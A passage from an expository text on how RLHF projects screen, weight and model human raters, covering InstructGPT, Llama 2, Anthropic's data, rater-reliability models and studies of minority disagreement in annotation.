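1. Candidates flagged sensitive prompts and answers, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, violent or political content. The researchers compared the flags with their own.
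2. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared the rankings with theirs.
3. Candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two tests and an average of 6 out of 7 on the third. Because they could not score the fourth criterion objectively, they made the final selection subjectively, using anonymized results. They selected about 40 contractors from an initial pool whose size they don't report, so the number of people rejected is unknown.

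The fourth criterion was meant to produce a team that could together recognize sensitive content across many groups, and for legal reasons the researchers couldn't select by demographic characteristics. But the first criterion may have worked against this aim. Suppose the researchers flag 25 of 100 items. One candidate flags the same 25 and another 26 that she recognizes as insults to her own community. Her agreement is 74%, just below the cutoff. A second candidate flags nothing and scores 75%. Since the cutoffs were soft, the researchers could still have chosen the first candidate, but only if they examined her extra flags and saw them as knowledge they lacked.

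The 75% cutoff for rankings was also demanding if InstructGPT's researchers disagreed as often as the summarization researchers did. On average, a summarization researcher would have scored 73% when compared with one colleague, below the cutoff.

Nineteen of the roughly 40 raters answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three quarters were under 35, and almost 90% had a university degree. All 19 agreed that the instructions had made their task clear, and nearly all enjoyed the work. These are good signs for the working relationship, but more than half of the raters didn't answer, and rejected candidates weren't surveyed.

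Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged their own influence, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". Besides selecting the raters, they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a chat room. They also noted that OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and that for much of the project these customers came from a waitlist whose first members were OpenAI employees. They did not claim that the researchers, the raters or the customers were the right people to decide how the model should behave.

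### A change of priorities during the project

The researchers' standard also changed between training and evaluation. They told raters labeling the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks, because these were "what we really care about". They had put helpfulness first in training because teaching the model when to refuse required difficult design decisions that they left for later.

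Suppose a customer asks for an advertisement claiming that a herbal tea cures migraines. In answer A, the model writes a persuasive advertisement. In answer B, it explains that it can't make the medical claim and promotes the tea's flavor instead. A rater should probably prefer A under the training priorities, because it does what the customer asked, but she should prefer B under the evaluation priorities. If she chose B both times, she would be wrong in training and right in evaluation, even though she had not become more careful.

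The evaluation instructions also allowed raters to make an exception and favor a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject wasn't high-stakes. In borderline cases, raters were to consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This mixes the two kinds of labeling that Röttger and colleagues distinguished. Raters start with the developer's rules but settle borderline cases by their own preference, so two raters can both follow the instructions correctly and still choose different answers.

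Developers need to record the date and the instructions in use with each score for agreement with researchers. Ouyang and colleagues revised their instructions throughout the project, partly to fix confusing or inconsistent passages. Combining scores from before and after a revision may make raters who adapted quickly look inconsistent and raters who kept following the old rules look careless.

### Raters who took no screening test

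Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters from the same vendors to see whether InstructGPT's results depended on the people who had trained it. These held-out raters produced no training data and took no screening test. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. The margins of error are 1.3 and 1.5 points, so the gap is probably not due to chance.

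The comparison shows that untested raters could judge answers to complex requests at least as consistently as screened ones, but not that screening lowered agreement. The held-out raters worked only on evaluation, so if the screened raters' figure comes from the training data, the two groups judged different answers and followed different priorities. Either difference could explain the gap.

Agreement within a group also doesn't show how well its members matched the researchers, which two of the screening tests measured. The held-out raters could have agreed with each other because they shared a preference that the researchers didn't have, as may have happened with the Reddit summaries in 2019. The screened group could also have disagreed more because the fourth criterion brought in people who knew about different topics and communities.

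The held-out raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened raters did. This is good evidence that the improvement did more than please one small team. But GPT-3 often failed to follow instructions at all, and people with different tastes can agree that an answer is worse if it ignores the request. Closer comparisons, such as the one between the two wedding messages, would be a harder test.

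In another experiment, the researchers split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that the raters had a lot in common. It doesn't show how well the models would predict the choices of people who failed the screening test, unless those people resembled the ones who passed.

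To test the screening directly, researchers could ask rejected candidates to label the same comparisons as the people who passed, under the same instructions. They could then train a reward model on each set of labels and ask users to compare the results. The InstructGPT experiments show that the model appealed to people outside the original team, but without such a test they can't show what the screening contributed.

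### Meta's tests and Anthropic's decision not to filter

Meta used similar tests for the chat version of its Llama 2 model. According to *Llama 2* (2023), candidates had to agree with the team's criteria on 80% of the answers in one test, and with the team's answers on more than 26 of 31 questions in another. The second threshold is stricter, at 27 matches or 87%. A candidate who agreed with the team 80% of the time on average would have only about a 23% chance of passing it.

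Whether these marks were reasonable depends on the questions. Raters should be able to reach 87% on clear violations of a safety rule. On close comparisons of two good answers, that mark would be higher than the agreement among OpenAI's own researchers, and the test would mainly select people who shared the Meta team's tastes. Meta's team also found that data from different vendors could lead to markedly different model performance, which is a practical reason to check raters.

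The team also used its own judgment to exclude some choices by raters who had passed. Raters wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and, for safety data, marked whether each answer was safe. If a rater preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, Meta left the comparison out, because the team believed that people would also prefer safer answers. Some of those choices were surely mistakes, but where a rater did prefer the unsafe answer, the team removed evidence against its own belief. This may be the right policy for a safety model, but the resulting data can't be used to measure how often people prefer safe answers.

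In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic spot-checked raters' writing instead of filtering raters by agreement. They mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", because the project was meant to test training techniques rather than define those words. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters about 63% of the time.

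The raw percentages are hard to compare because OpenAI's first project gave raters four options and the later projects gave them two. The table's last column corrects for chance agreement, assuming that people chose each position equally often.

| Project | Options | Researcher and rater agree | Corrected for chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ziegler and colleagues, happy continuations | 4 | 44% | 0.25 |
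| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, all training data | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Bai and colleagues | 2 | 63% | 0.26 |

Anthropic's researchers thus agreed with their raters about as much as OpenAI's researchers had agreed with theirs in 2019. OpenAI treated the low agreement as a problem and supervised its raters more closely, while Anthropic trained on the unfiltered data.

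Some of the disagreement between Anthropic's raters and researchers is easier to accept because of how Anthropic collected its data. In the helpfulness task, raters brought their own requests to the model and chose the reply that helped them more. A rater who asks for advice on a letter to her landlord knows what she wants the letter to achieve, while a researcher who reads the conversation later has to guess. InstructGPT's raters usually had to guess too, because most of the prompts they judged came from customers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses could be wrong.

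Anthropic's results show that preference data can be useful for training without high agreement between raters and researchers. Reward models trained on the data did much better than ordinary language models on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which Bai and colleagues took as confirmation that the raters had taught the models "the desired lessons". Raters also preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, although the researchers warn against reading much into this result. Anthropic didn't train a second model on filtered data, so we can't tell whether filtering would have made the model better or worse.

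Researchers can also raise agreement by changing the question. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared raters who gave one overall preference with raters who judged helpfulness and safety separately. Agreement between raters was 61.65% for the overall preference, 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety. Raters also agreed more with the researchers when they judged the two separately. To give an overall preference, each rater has to decide how much safety is worth giving up for a more helpful answer. Some raters who look unreliable on that question may weigh helpfulness and safety differently from the researchers.

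### The case for selection and the case against

Two surveys treat selection by agreement as ordinary quality control. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) presents it as a remedy for mismatches between researchers' intentions and raters' behavior, and describes how researchers select high-agreement raters as "super raters". *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists agreement among raters and agreement between raters and experts as standard screening criteria. Saying "experts" instead of "researchers" makes the practice sound better justified than it may be. Medical experts know things that most raters don't, but machine learning researchers have no special authority on everyday questions such as how to decline a wedding invitation.

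The best argument for selecting raters this way is that it makes the labels more consistent. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most of the InstructGPT comparisons. If Ana received some of the wedding messages and Ewa the rest, the labels would favor short replies on Ana's items and warm ones on Ewa's, and the reward model would have no information to explain the difference. Hiring raters who apply the same standard avoids these contradictions, but clearer rules about length would too, without requiring raters to share the researchers' taste.

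Researchers can also catch errors that raters share, which a latent-truth model would count as reliability. They can do this by reviewing disagreements and asking the raters to explain their choices, without removing everyone who disagrees with them. The explanations may show that the instructions were at fault.

Selecting raters who agree with researchers can also be defended on the grounds that a company decides what its product should do and has to answer for the result. If it trains raters to apply its policy, critics know whom to blame for the policy. If it calls the labels "human preferences", the public can seem to have chosen the policy, even though the company chose the raters. This argument therefore supports selection only if the company is open about it, as OpenAI was with InstructGPT. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) likewise takes testing against the designers'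 labels as a sign that raters are there to extend the designers' judgments.

The main objection is that selection narrows the range of preferences in the data before anyone can measure that range. If raters who like warm messages, as Ewa does, fail the screening test, the developer may take the close agreement among the remaining raters as evidence that most users would agree.

Both OpenAI teams recognized part of this problem. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that raters should include members of affected groups when people might disagree about a model's behavior. In a survey of 21 of their raters, 45% were American and 30% were Filipino. Ouyang and colleagues suggested that developers might give more weight to raters from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group. A scheme that weights raters by their agreement with researchers might give those raters a low weight,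 particularly if no researcher belongs to the group.

The evidence that selection itself improves the data is weak. Raters' agreement with researchers rose a lot between OpenAI's two summarization projects, but the second project also gave raters more feedback, an hourly wage and two summaries to compare instead of four, any of which could have contributed. Among raters who had already passed selection, removing those with lower agreement brought no benefit. The results of all these projects support training raters and talking to them about disagreements more than they support a high cutoff.

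### What developers have disclosed since

OpenAI published less about its raters after InstructGPT. *Decoding Alignment*, an August 2025 survey of how developers set values and collect data, found no further information from OpenAI about how it hired, selected or prepared raters for GPT-4 and later work. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell from OpenAI's publications up to then whether the company still selected raters by their agreement with researchers, what score a candidate needed, or whether the people it rejected differed from those it hired.

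In the original survey of InstructGPT's raters, 53% of the 19 respondents described their ethnicity as Southeast Asian. *Decoding Alignment* misreports this as 53% of the raters being based in Southeast Asia. The figure doesn't show where the respondents lived, and it excludes raters who didn't answer the survey.

The 75% cutoffs from 2022 are still among the most specific figures that a leading developer has published, but they apply to a team of about 40 people who worked on a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. The filtering rules that NVIDIA described for HelpSteer3 in 2025 compare raters' votes with one another, not with researchers' answers. The OpenAI guidelines that 404 Media reported on in 2026 concern contractors suspected of using AI, and the reported passages give no agreement threshold.

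## Rater error inside reward models

Raters who pass a screening test still disagree with one another, and training a reward model on their votes requires an assumption about why. The usual assumption is that all disagreement is chance error. Newer models add a reliability parameter for each rater and estimate it during training. The standard for judging each rater is then the ranking of answers that the model learns from all the raters' votes, including that rater's own.

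### One reward for everyone

The Bradley–Terry formula is $P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function. It has no term for the rater. When the five raters split three to two over the wedding message, the best fit gives each of them a 60% chance of choosing the short one, even if Ana would choose it every time and Ewa never would.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences and notes that a comparison doesn't show how much the rater valued caution or brevity. The model fits every vote using a single number per answer, so a difference in taste between two raters can only appear as noise.

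The model also assumes that errors become very rare when one answer is much better. At a gap of 6, it expects one vote in about 400 to go to the worse answer. People who click the wrong button do so on easy comparisons too. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, allowed for this in an early RLHF project, in which contractors compared clips of simulated robots and Atari games that lasted one or two seconds. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people's error rate doesn't fall to zero however large the difference is. The formula becomes

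$$P(A \succ B) = 0.9\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + 0.05$$

Assuming that 10% of votes are random clicks limits the damage from a single odd vote. When two answers' rewards differ by 6 and someone votes for the lower-scored one, the plain model pulls the rewards together with almost the maximum force one vote can have. With the 10% allowance, the pull is about 4% of that maximum, because the model treats the vote as a random click. But the allowance is the same for every rater, so it doesn't help identify careless ones. It also discounts a sincere vote for an unpopular answer as heavily as a slip.

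### Two kinds of rater parameter

One way to let raters differ is to give each rater $j$ a sensitivity $\beta_j$, which multiplies the reward gap:

$$P_j(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta_j\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

A rater with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random. In *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark with simulated teachers, a rater with infinite $\beta$ always chooses the answer with the higher reward. A rater with negative $\beta$ tends to choose the answer with the lower reward.

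The other way is Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and colleagues proposed in 2013. Each rater has a probability $\eta_j$ of following the common ranking, and otherwise answers as if the ranking were upside down:

$$P_j(A \succ B) = \eta_j\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + (1-\eta_j)\,\sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

A rater with $\eta = 0.5$ answers at random. If every rater has $\eta = 0.95$, the formula is the same as the one with the 10% allowance.

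The table gives the probability that a rater chooses the answer with the higher reward.

| Model | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 2 | Gap of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 62% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 10% random answers | 61% | 84% | 95% |
| Rater with $\beta = 0.5$ | 56% | 73% | 95% |
| Rater with $\eta = 0.8$ | 57% | 73% | 80% |

The last two raters perform about the same at a gap of 2, but only the one with the low $\beta$ does well on obvious cases. A low $\beta$ therefore describes a rater who misses small differences in quality, and a low $\eta$ describes one who sometimes answers without reading.

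Below 0.5, $\eta$ reverses the meaning of a vote. Say the gap between A and B is either +2 or −2, with equal odds, and Ewa, whose $\eta$ is 0.2, votes for A. If A is better, the probability of her vote is

$$0.2 \times 0.88 + 0.8 \times 0.12 \approx 0.27$$

and if B is better, it is about 0.73. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better falls from 0.50 to 0.27. The same vote from a rater with $\eta = 1$ would have raised it to 0.88. A sensitivity of about −0.5 has the same effect as Ewa's $\eta$. As with negative weights in the Dawid–Skene model, this correction is right only if Ewa reversed her answers by mistake.

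*Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) proposes a milder alternative, in which raters either follow the common ranking or respond to irrelevant features of the task, such as which side of the screen an answer is on. This is similar to MACE, in which a rater either gives the true answer or guesses from habit.

### How the majority becomes the standard

A rater's sensitivity changes during training according to how well her votes fit the current rewards. Let $\Delta$ be the reward of the answer she chose minus the reward of the other one. Training moves $\beta_j$ in proportion to

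$$\Delta\,\big(1 - \sigma(\beta_j \Delta)\big)$$

If a rater's $\beta$ is 1 and the reward gap between two answers is 2, a vote for the higher-reward answer raises $\beta$ by 0.24 units and a vote for the other lowers it by 1.76, so one vote against the model's ranking cancels about seven votes with it. At a gap of 0.2, the two effects are nearly equal, at 0.09 and 0.11. Raters therefore lose influence fastest when they disagree with the model's ranking of answers whose rewards are far apart.

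A rater's sensitivity, $\beta$, also scales her effect on the rewards. When two answers have equal rewards, a vote from someone with $\beta = 0.5$ moves the rewards half as far as a vote from someone with $\beta = 1$. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) notes that comparisons from raters with very low sensitivity look nearly random and have little influence. Raters who seem reliable therefore have more influence on the same rewards that are used to judge their reliability.

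Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, studied the outcome of this loop. Reversing the sign of every reward and sensitivity leaves the predictions unchanged, the same symmetry as in the labeling models. They chose between the two solutions by starting all rewards at zero and trusting every rater equally, so that the majority sets the direction of the first update. Later updates increase trust in raters who agree with that direction.

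Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on simulated experts whose true reward was known. With three reliable experts and one adversarial expert, who tended to prefer the worse option, the method found the right ranking in all 200 runs. With one reliable expert and three adversarial ones, it found the reversed ranking every time. In tests with ten experts, it was right about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones, and close to chance when the numbers were equal. They call this "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee".

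The results also depended on the initial rewards. When training began with large random rewards, the model found the right ranking in only 36% of runs with three reliable experts and one adversarial expert. The random rewards already implied a ranking before training on any votes, and the model learned to treat experts as reliable if they happened to agree with it.

An adversary in these simulations has the same reward function as everyone else but reports the opposite preferences. Few paid raters do this on purpose, but a group that consistently prefers different answers from other raters would produce similar votes, and the model would count those votes in reverse.

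### How much rater parameters help

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, compared several of these models on two sets of real comparisons. In one, 4,091 workers made 250,249 judgments about which of two photographed people was older. In the other, 624 workers made 11,763 judgments about which of two passages was harder to read. Accuracy is the share of pairs that a model orders correctly, according to the people's recorded ages or the passages' standardized reading levels.

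| Model | Faces | Passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Irrelevant-feature model | 79.16% | 69.47% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Sensitivity model of Shejole and colleagues | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Estimating rater reliability added at most 0.2 percentage points for faces and 2.0 for passages. The gain on faces was probably small partly because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed gold questions with large age gaps. When Shejole and colleagues added enough simulated spammers to make up 44% of the workers, the models that estimate reliability did best, while plain Bradley–Terry got much worse. Estimating rater reliability therefore seems more useful when the pool of raters is bad than when it has been screened well.

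Models with reliability parameters need enough votes from each worker. In simulations without adversarial workers, they lost some accuracy when data were sparse, because they had too little evidence about each worker. Crowd-BT also depends partly on an answer key because, according to Shejole and colleagues, its developers used gold questions to set the workers' initial reliability.

In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) estimated each user's reliability before training the reward model. They calculated a weight for each user from how that user's votes varied together with everyone else's, then took a weighted vote on each comparison. They tested this on simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 users, with 100 crowds of each size, comparing the movements of a walking robot. Most users had error rates between 15% and 40%. Measured against the simulator's own reward, the weighted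 vote made fewer errors than a majority vote in about 90% of crowds, usually by no more than 4 percentage points.

To test whether this affected training, they chose one crowd with an advantage of about 4 points and another with almost none. Robots trained on the first crowd's weighted labels did better than those trained on its majority labels in all three tasks. With the second crowd, there was little difference. The method requires every user to judge every comparison, which would be expensive for chatbot data, and it assumes that most users share the goal the developer wants to learn.

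In another simulation, 11 users wanted a hopping robot to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. The weights of the two groups fell on opposite sides of zero, so the pooled labels counted the four users' votes in reverse. But the pattern also showed that there was a second group. After the robot had trained longer and could do both, the pattern disappeared, because its better performances now pleased both groups. Whether the same people look reliable can therefore depend on which outputs they are judging.

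Developers can also use sensitivities to decide which teacher to ask. Hosseini and colleagues summarize two projects on this choice. Barnett and colleagues assumed each teacher's sensitivity was known and chose the teacher whose answer would be most valuable for the next comparison. Freedman and colleagues later estimated the teachers' characteristics as well.

A teacher who makes some mistakes can be more informative than one who makes none. A teacher with infinite $\beta$ always chooses the better answer, whether the gap in reward is 0.5 or 2, so her votes reveal the order of the answers but not the size of the gap. A teacher with $\beta = 1$ chooses the better answer 62% of the time when the gap is 0.5 and 88% of the time when it is 2, so her error rate over many votes shows how large the gap is.

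### Reliability estimates for language models

The tests above used facts or simulated rewards as the standard. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied reliability estimates to human preferences about chatbot answers. They used direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods, which train the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same logistic formula, with a reward implied by the language model's probabilities.

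Huang and colleagues first fit a Dawid–Skene model with three possible true labels: A is better, B is better, or the two are tied. They drop the estimated ties and train on the rest. Comparisons on which reliable raters agree get more weight, but even an evenly split vote keeps more than half the weight of a unanimous one. When they let the weight of split votes fall close to zero, the method did no better than ordinary DPO. This may be partly because the smaller weights also made the training updates smaller.

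The main dataset was *MultiPref*, with 10,461 comparisons by 227 raters. The team scored the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, benchmarks in which a language model judges answers against those of an older GPT-4 model. With DPO on Llama-3-8B, the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The two related methods gained 1.2 and 1.5 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, one method gained 2.4 points, while DPO and the third method lost 1.1 and 0.4 points.

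Some of the improvement may come from removing contested items. The method dropped 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when every vote counted equally. As a check, Huang and colleagues ran ordinary DPO after removing the comparisons on which raters had reported the least confidence. This raised the Arena-Hard score to 45.2%, achieving about half of the full method's gain without estimating rater reliability, but it slightly lowered the basic win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

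Most raters in *MultiPref* had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8, and a few scored below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that these low scores came mainly from people who had labeled very few comparisons, so dismissing everyone below 0.4 would mostly remove newcomers.

Their second dataset, from HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its raters, so the team treated each position in the list of ratings as one person. Everyone who gave a third rating, for example, counted as the same rater. Scores on Arena-Hard still rose with all three methods and both base models, but these gains can't come from finding careless individuals. A position may partly reflect how contested the items were, because NVIDIA collected a fourth and fifth rating only when the first three differed widely.

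On these benchmarks, a language-model judge often chose the answers of the models trained this way. Its choices reflect preferences, as the raters' choices do, so they don't show that the discounted raters were wrong.

Other recent work lets reliability vary by subject. According to Hosseini and colleagues, Czempin and colleagues learn a reward model together with rater sensitivities that can depend on context, so a rater could count for more on code than on poetry. The sensitivities can't be negative, so a rater's votes may get no weight but are never reversed. They decide when to stop training by checking the model against a trusted subset of the data, so whoever labeled that subset helps set the standard of correctness.

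### Raters who want different things

All these models assume one common ranking that raters follow more or less closely. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what an ordinary reward model learns when no such ranking exists. Their term "hidden context" covers anything that affects a vote but isn't visible to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions she received.

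A reward model trained on pairwise comparisons provably ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of votes it would get against each alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give any answer any score, so a real reward model matches the rule only approximately.

A third reply to the wedding invitation, a rambling version of the warm message, shows how the rule can differ from a majority vote. Ana, Ben and Carla rank the short message first, the warm one second and the rambling one third. David and Ewa rank the warm one first, the rambling one second and the short one third.

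| Message | Against short | Against warm | Against rambling | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Warm | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The short message beats each of the others three votes to two, but the warm message has the higher average and gets the higher reward. The fitted reward gap of about 0.31 implies that 58% of raters prefer the warm message to the short one, when only 40% do. The warm message may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last, but the short message would win if the rambling message weren't in the data.

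Raters can exploit this. If Ana and Ben falsely reported that they preferred the rambling message to the warm one, the warm message's average would fall to 50% and the short message would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

Comparisons also leave out how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and harms the students who need the money. If the information is worth minus one point to each of the 80% who don't need it and 20 points to each of the other 20%, including it adds an average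 of 3.2 points per user, but users still prefer answers without it by four to one. Adding rater parameters could make this worse, because the low-income students disagree with the common ranking and would look unreliable.

To detect such cases, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that estimate a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They used data from Anthropic in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labeling which raters had judged which. The models identified answers on which the two goals conflicted. When the team penalized answers with uncertain scores, the models were much less likely to favor responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training.

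*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review, cites a proof that pairwise votes don't determine the mix of preferences among raters, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary to identify that mix. If half the raters rank three answers in one order and the other half in the opposite order, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if all the raters tossed coins. Full rankings would distinguish the two cases, because the first produces only two of the six possible orders.

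### Pooling votes or keeping them

A developer with several votes per comparison can pool them into one label before training or keep them all. Pooling by majority exaggerates agreement. If 60% of all potential raters prefer short messages, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will favor the short message 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 will do so 85% of the time. A reward model trained on many of these labels learns a reward gap between the short and long message of 0.77 with five raters and about 1.7 with 25, while the gap that matches the raters' actual preferences is 0.41. Adding raters therefore makes the label more likely to match what most raters prefer, but it also makes the reward model overstate the strength of that preference more.

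Whether this exaggeration is a problem depends on why the other 40% of raters disagreed. If they misread the messages, it moves the model closer to the right answer, but if they prefer warm messages, it makes the model overconfident about what people want. Keeping every vote preserves the 60% figure, but it also keeps the careless votes unless the developer estimates each rater's reliability or removes careless raters some other way.

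A model can also learn to predict the share of people who prefer each answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language models to read two responses and state the probability that a randomly chosen rater would prefer the second. For a predicted probability $p$ and a single vote $y$, which is 1 if the rater preferred the second response and 0 otherwise, one of their methods gives the model a reward of

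$$1 - (p - y)^2$$

If 60% of raters prefer the second response, a prediction of 1 scores 0.60 on average, while a prediction of 0.6 scores 0.76, the highest possible average. The model can therefore learn the true share from many similar comparisons, even if each has only one vote.

Li and colleagues compared two ways of allocating 50,000 labels. They trained one version of Gemma-2-9B on 50,000 comparisons with one label each, and another on 5,000 comparisons with the average of ten labels each. On 1,000 new comparisons, the mean squared error of the predicted shares was 0.076 for the first version and 0.097 for the second. This suggests that labeling more comparisons may help more than collecting repeated labels on the same ones, but the result isn't conclusive because the two versions also used different training methods. Adjusting the untrained model's confidence with a single number gave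 an error of 0.084, lower than that of the version trained on averaged labels.

Gemini, a Google language model, labeled the data in this experiment by answering as randomly chosen personas, so the predicted shares describe those personas' choices. With human raters, the shares would describe the people whose votes the developer kept, and those people may differ from the chatbot's users.

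## Telling careless raters from raters who disagree

A low reliability score can mean that a rater wasn't paying attention, or that she read carefully and disagreed with the reference standard. The votes alone rarely show which. Several studies suggest that many of the answers developers discount reflect careful judgment, although the studies' headline figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Other research finds that raters sometimes have no settled preference, even when they are trying to answer well. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs more evidence, such as a second answer from the same rater or a written reason.

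### Raters whom the majority label leaves out

Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, examined whether majority labels represent all raters equally well. They used three public datasets with eight yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a text was hateful, had a positive tone or expressed disgust. For each rater, they calculated kappa between that person's labels and the majority labels. On the disgust task, 27 of the 82 raters had a kappa below 0.3. On the sentiment task, agreement was very low for more than 450 of 1,481 raters. If anything, these scores overstate agreement, because each rater's own vote helped form the majority and the texts had only three or four votes each on average.

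It seems unlikely that a third of the raters were careless, but the scores can't rule it out. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore compared demographic groups in the sentiment data, where raters had reported their own demographics. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 and Black raters 0.37, a statistically significant gap. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. If carelessness were equally common in every group, it wouldn't produce a gap between them, so the result is some evidence of a real difference in judgment.

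The gap in kappa between White and Black raters is small, however. Kappa varied so much within each group that a randomly chosen White rater would score higher than a randomly chosen Black rater only about 55% of the time. The reported test implies about 2,390 observations, but the dataset has 1,481 raters. If the analysis counted some raters more than once, the gap is less certain than it looks. The stronger finding is that the majority label fits many individual raters badly, and in this dataset their demographic group explains little of the mismatch.

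### Prompts with several acceptable answers

Some raters who are outvoted have no objection to the winning answer, because they would have accepted more than one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Malaysians from several ethnic groups to judge chatbot responses to questions on local life, including language, religion and work. The final data cover 20 participants and 107 prompts. Each prompt came with three responses, and three participants marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a short written reason. The researchers told participants that there was no single correct answer and that they could accept as many responses as they liked.

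On 85 of the prompts (79%), two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. A developer who kept only the most accepted response would discard others that a majority had also accepted. Chua and colleagues call these discarded responses a hidden consensus.

Careless participants could have produced the same figure. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses, or 65%. Suppose they had read nothing and accepted each response at random at that rate, $p$. The probability that a response gets at least two of three votes is then

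$$q = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 0.72$$

Replacing $p$ with $q$ in the same formula gives a probability of about 80% that at least two of the three responses reach a majority. A stricter count has the same weakness, because all three participants accepted two or more of the same responses on 21% of the prompts, and random acceptance would produce this on about 18%.

Chua and colleagues considered this objection and found no sign that participants who accepted more responses agreed less with the others. The check is weak because only two other people judged each response. If acceptance were random, 88% of the responses that a participant accepted would still have majority support.

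The written reasons are better evidence of real disagreement, because people who click at random wouldn't usually write reasons that fit what they clicked on. One prompt asked about showing solidarity with Gaza at work. All three participants accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted another because it weighed moral principle against career obligations and offered realistic options. Another prompt concerned a village proverb, and the discarded response explained it as a gentle invitation rather than an insult. But the researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the cases show that some discarded responses had thoughtful support, but not how many.

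Two people make a majority in this design, so one changed vote can create or remove a hidden consensus. The researchers also didn't train a reward model. A reward model that learns from comparisons scores every response, and it can give two acceptable responses similar scores even if raters slightly prefer one. On 44 of the 107 prompts, responses tied for first place. Choosing a single winner in these cases records a clear preference that nobody expressed, whereas a soft label would preserve the tie.

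### Where hate speech begins

Raters can also notice the same thing in a text but have different thresholds for labeling it. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied *HateXplain*, a public dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. The workers disagreed on 950 posts in the test data. On 405 of these (43%), the votes split only between hate speech and offensive, so all three workers saw something wrong with the post but disagreed about how bad it was.

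If the workers had answered at random, only 25% of their disagreements would have been of this kind. But a worker who reads a little too quickly, rather than clicking at random, is also more likely to confuse two neighboring categories than two distant ones.

The words that workers highlighted also help test whether disagreement comes from carelessness. Muhumuza and colleagues measured the overlap between each pair of workers by dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. Among pairs who chose different labels, 58% had an overlap above one half, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs with different labels and 0.57 for pairs with the same label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the disagreements came mainly from workers who had missed the relevant words, the pairs with different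 labels should have overlapped less.

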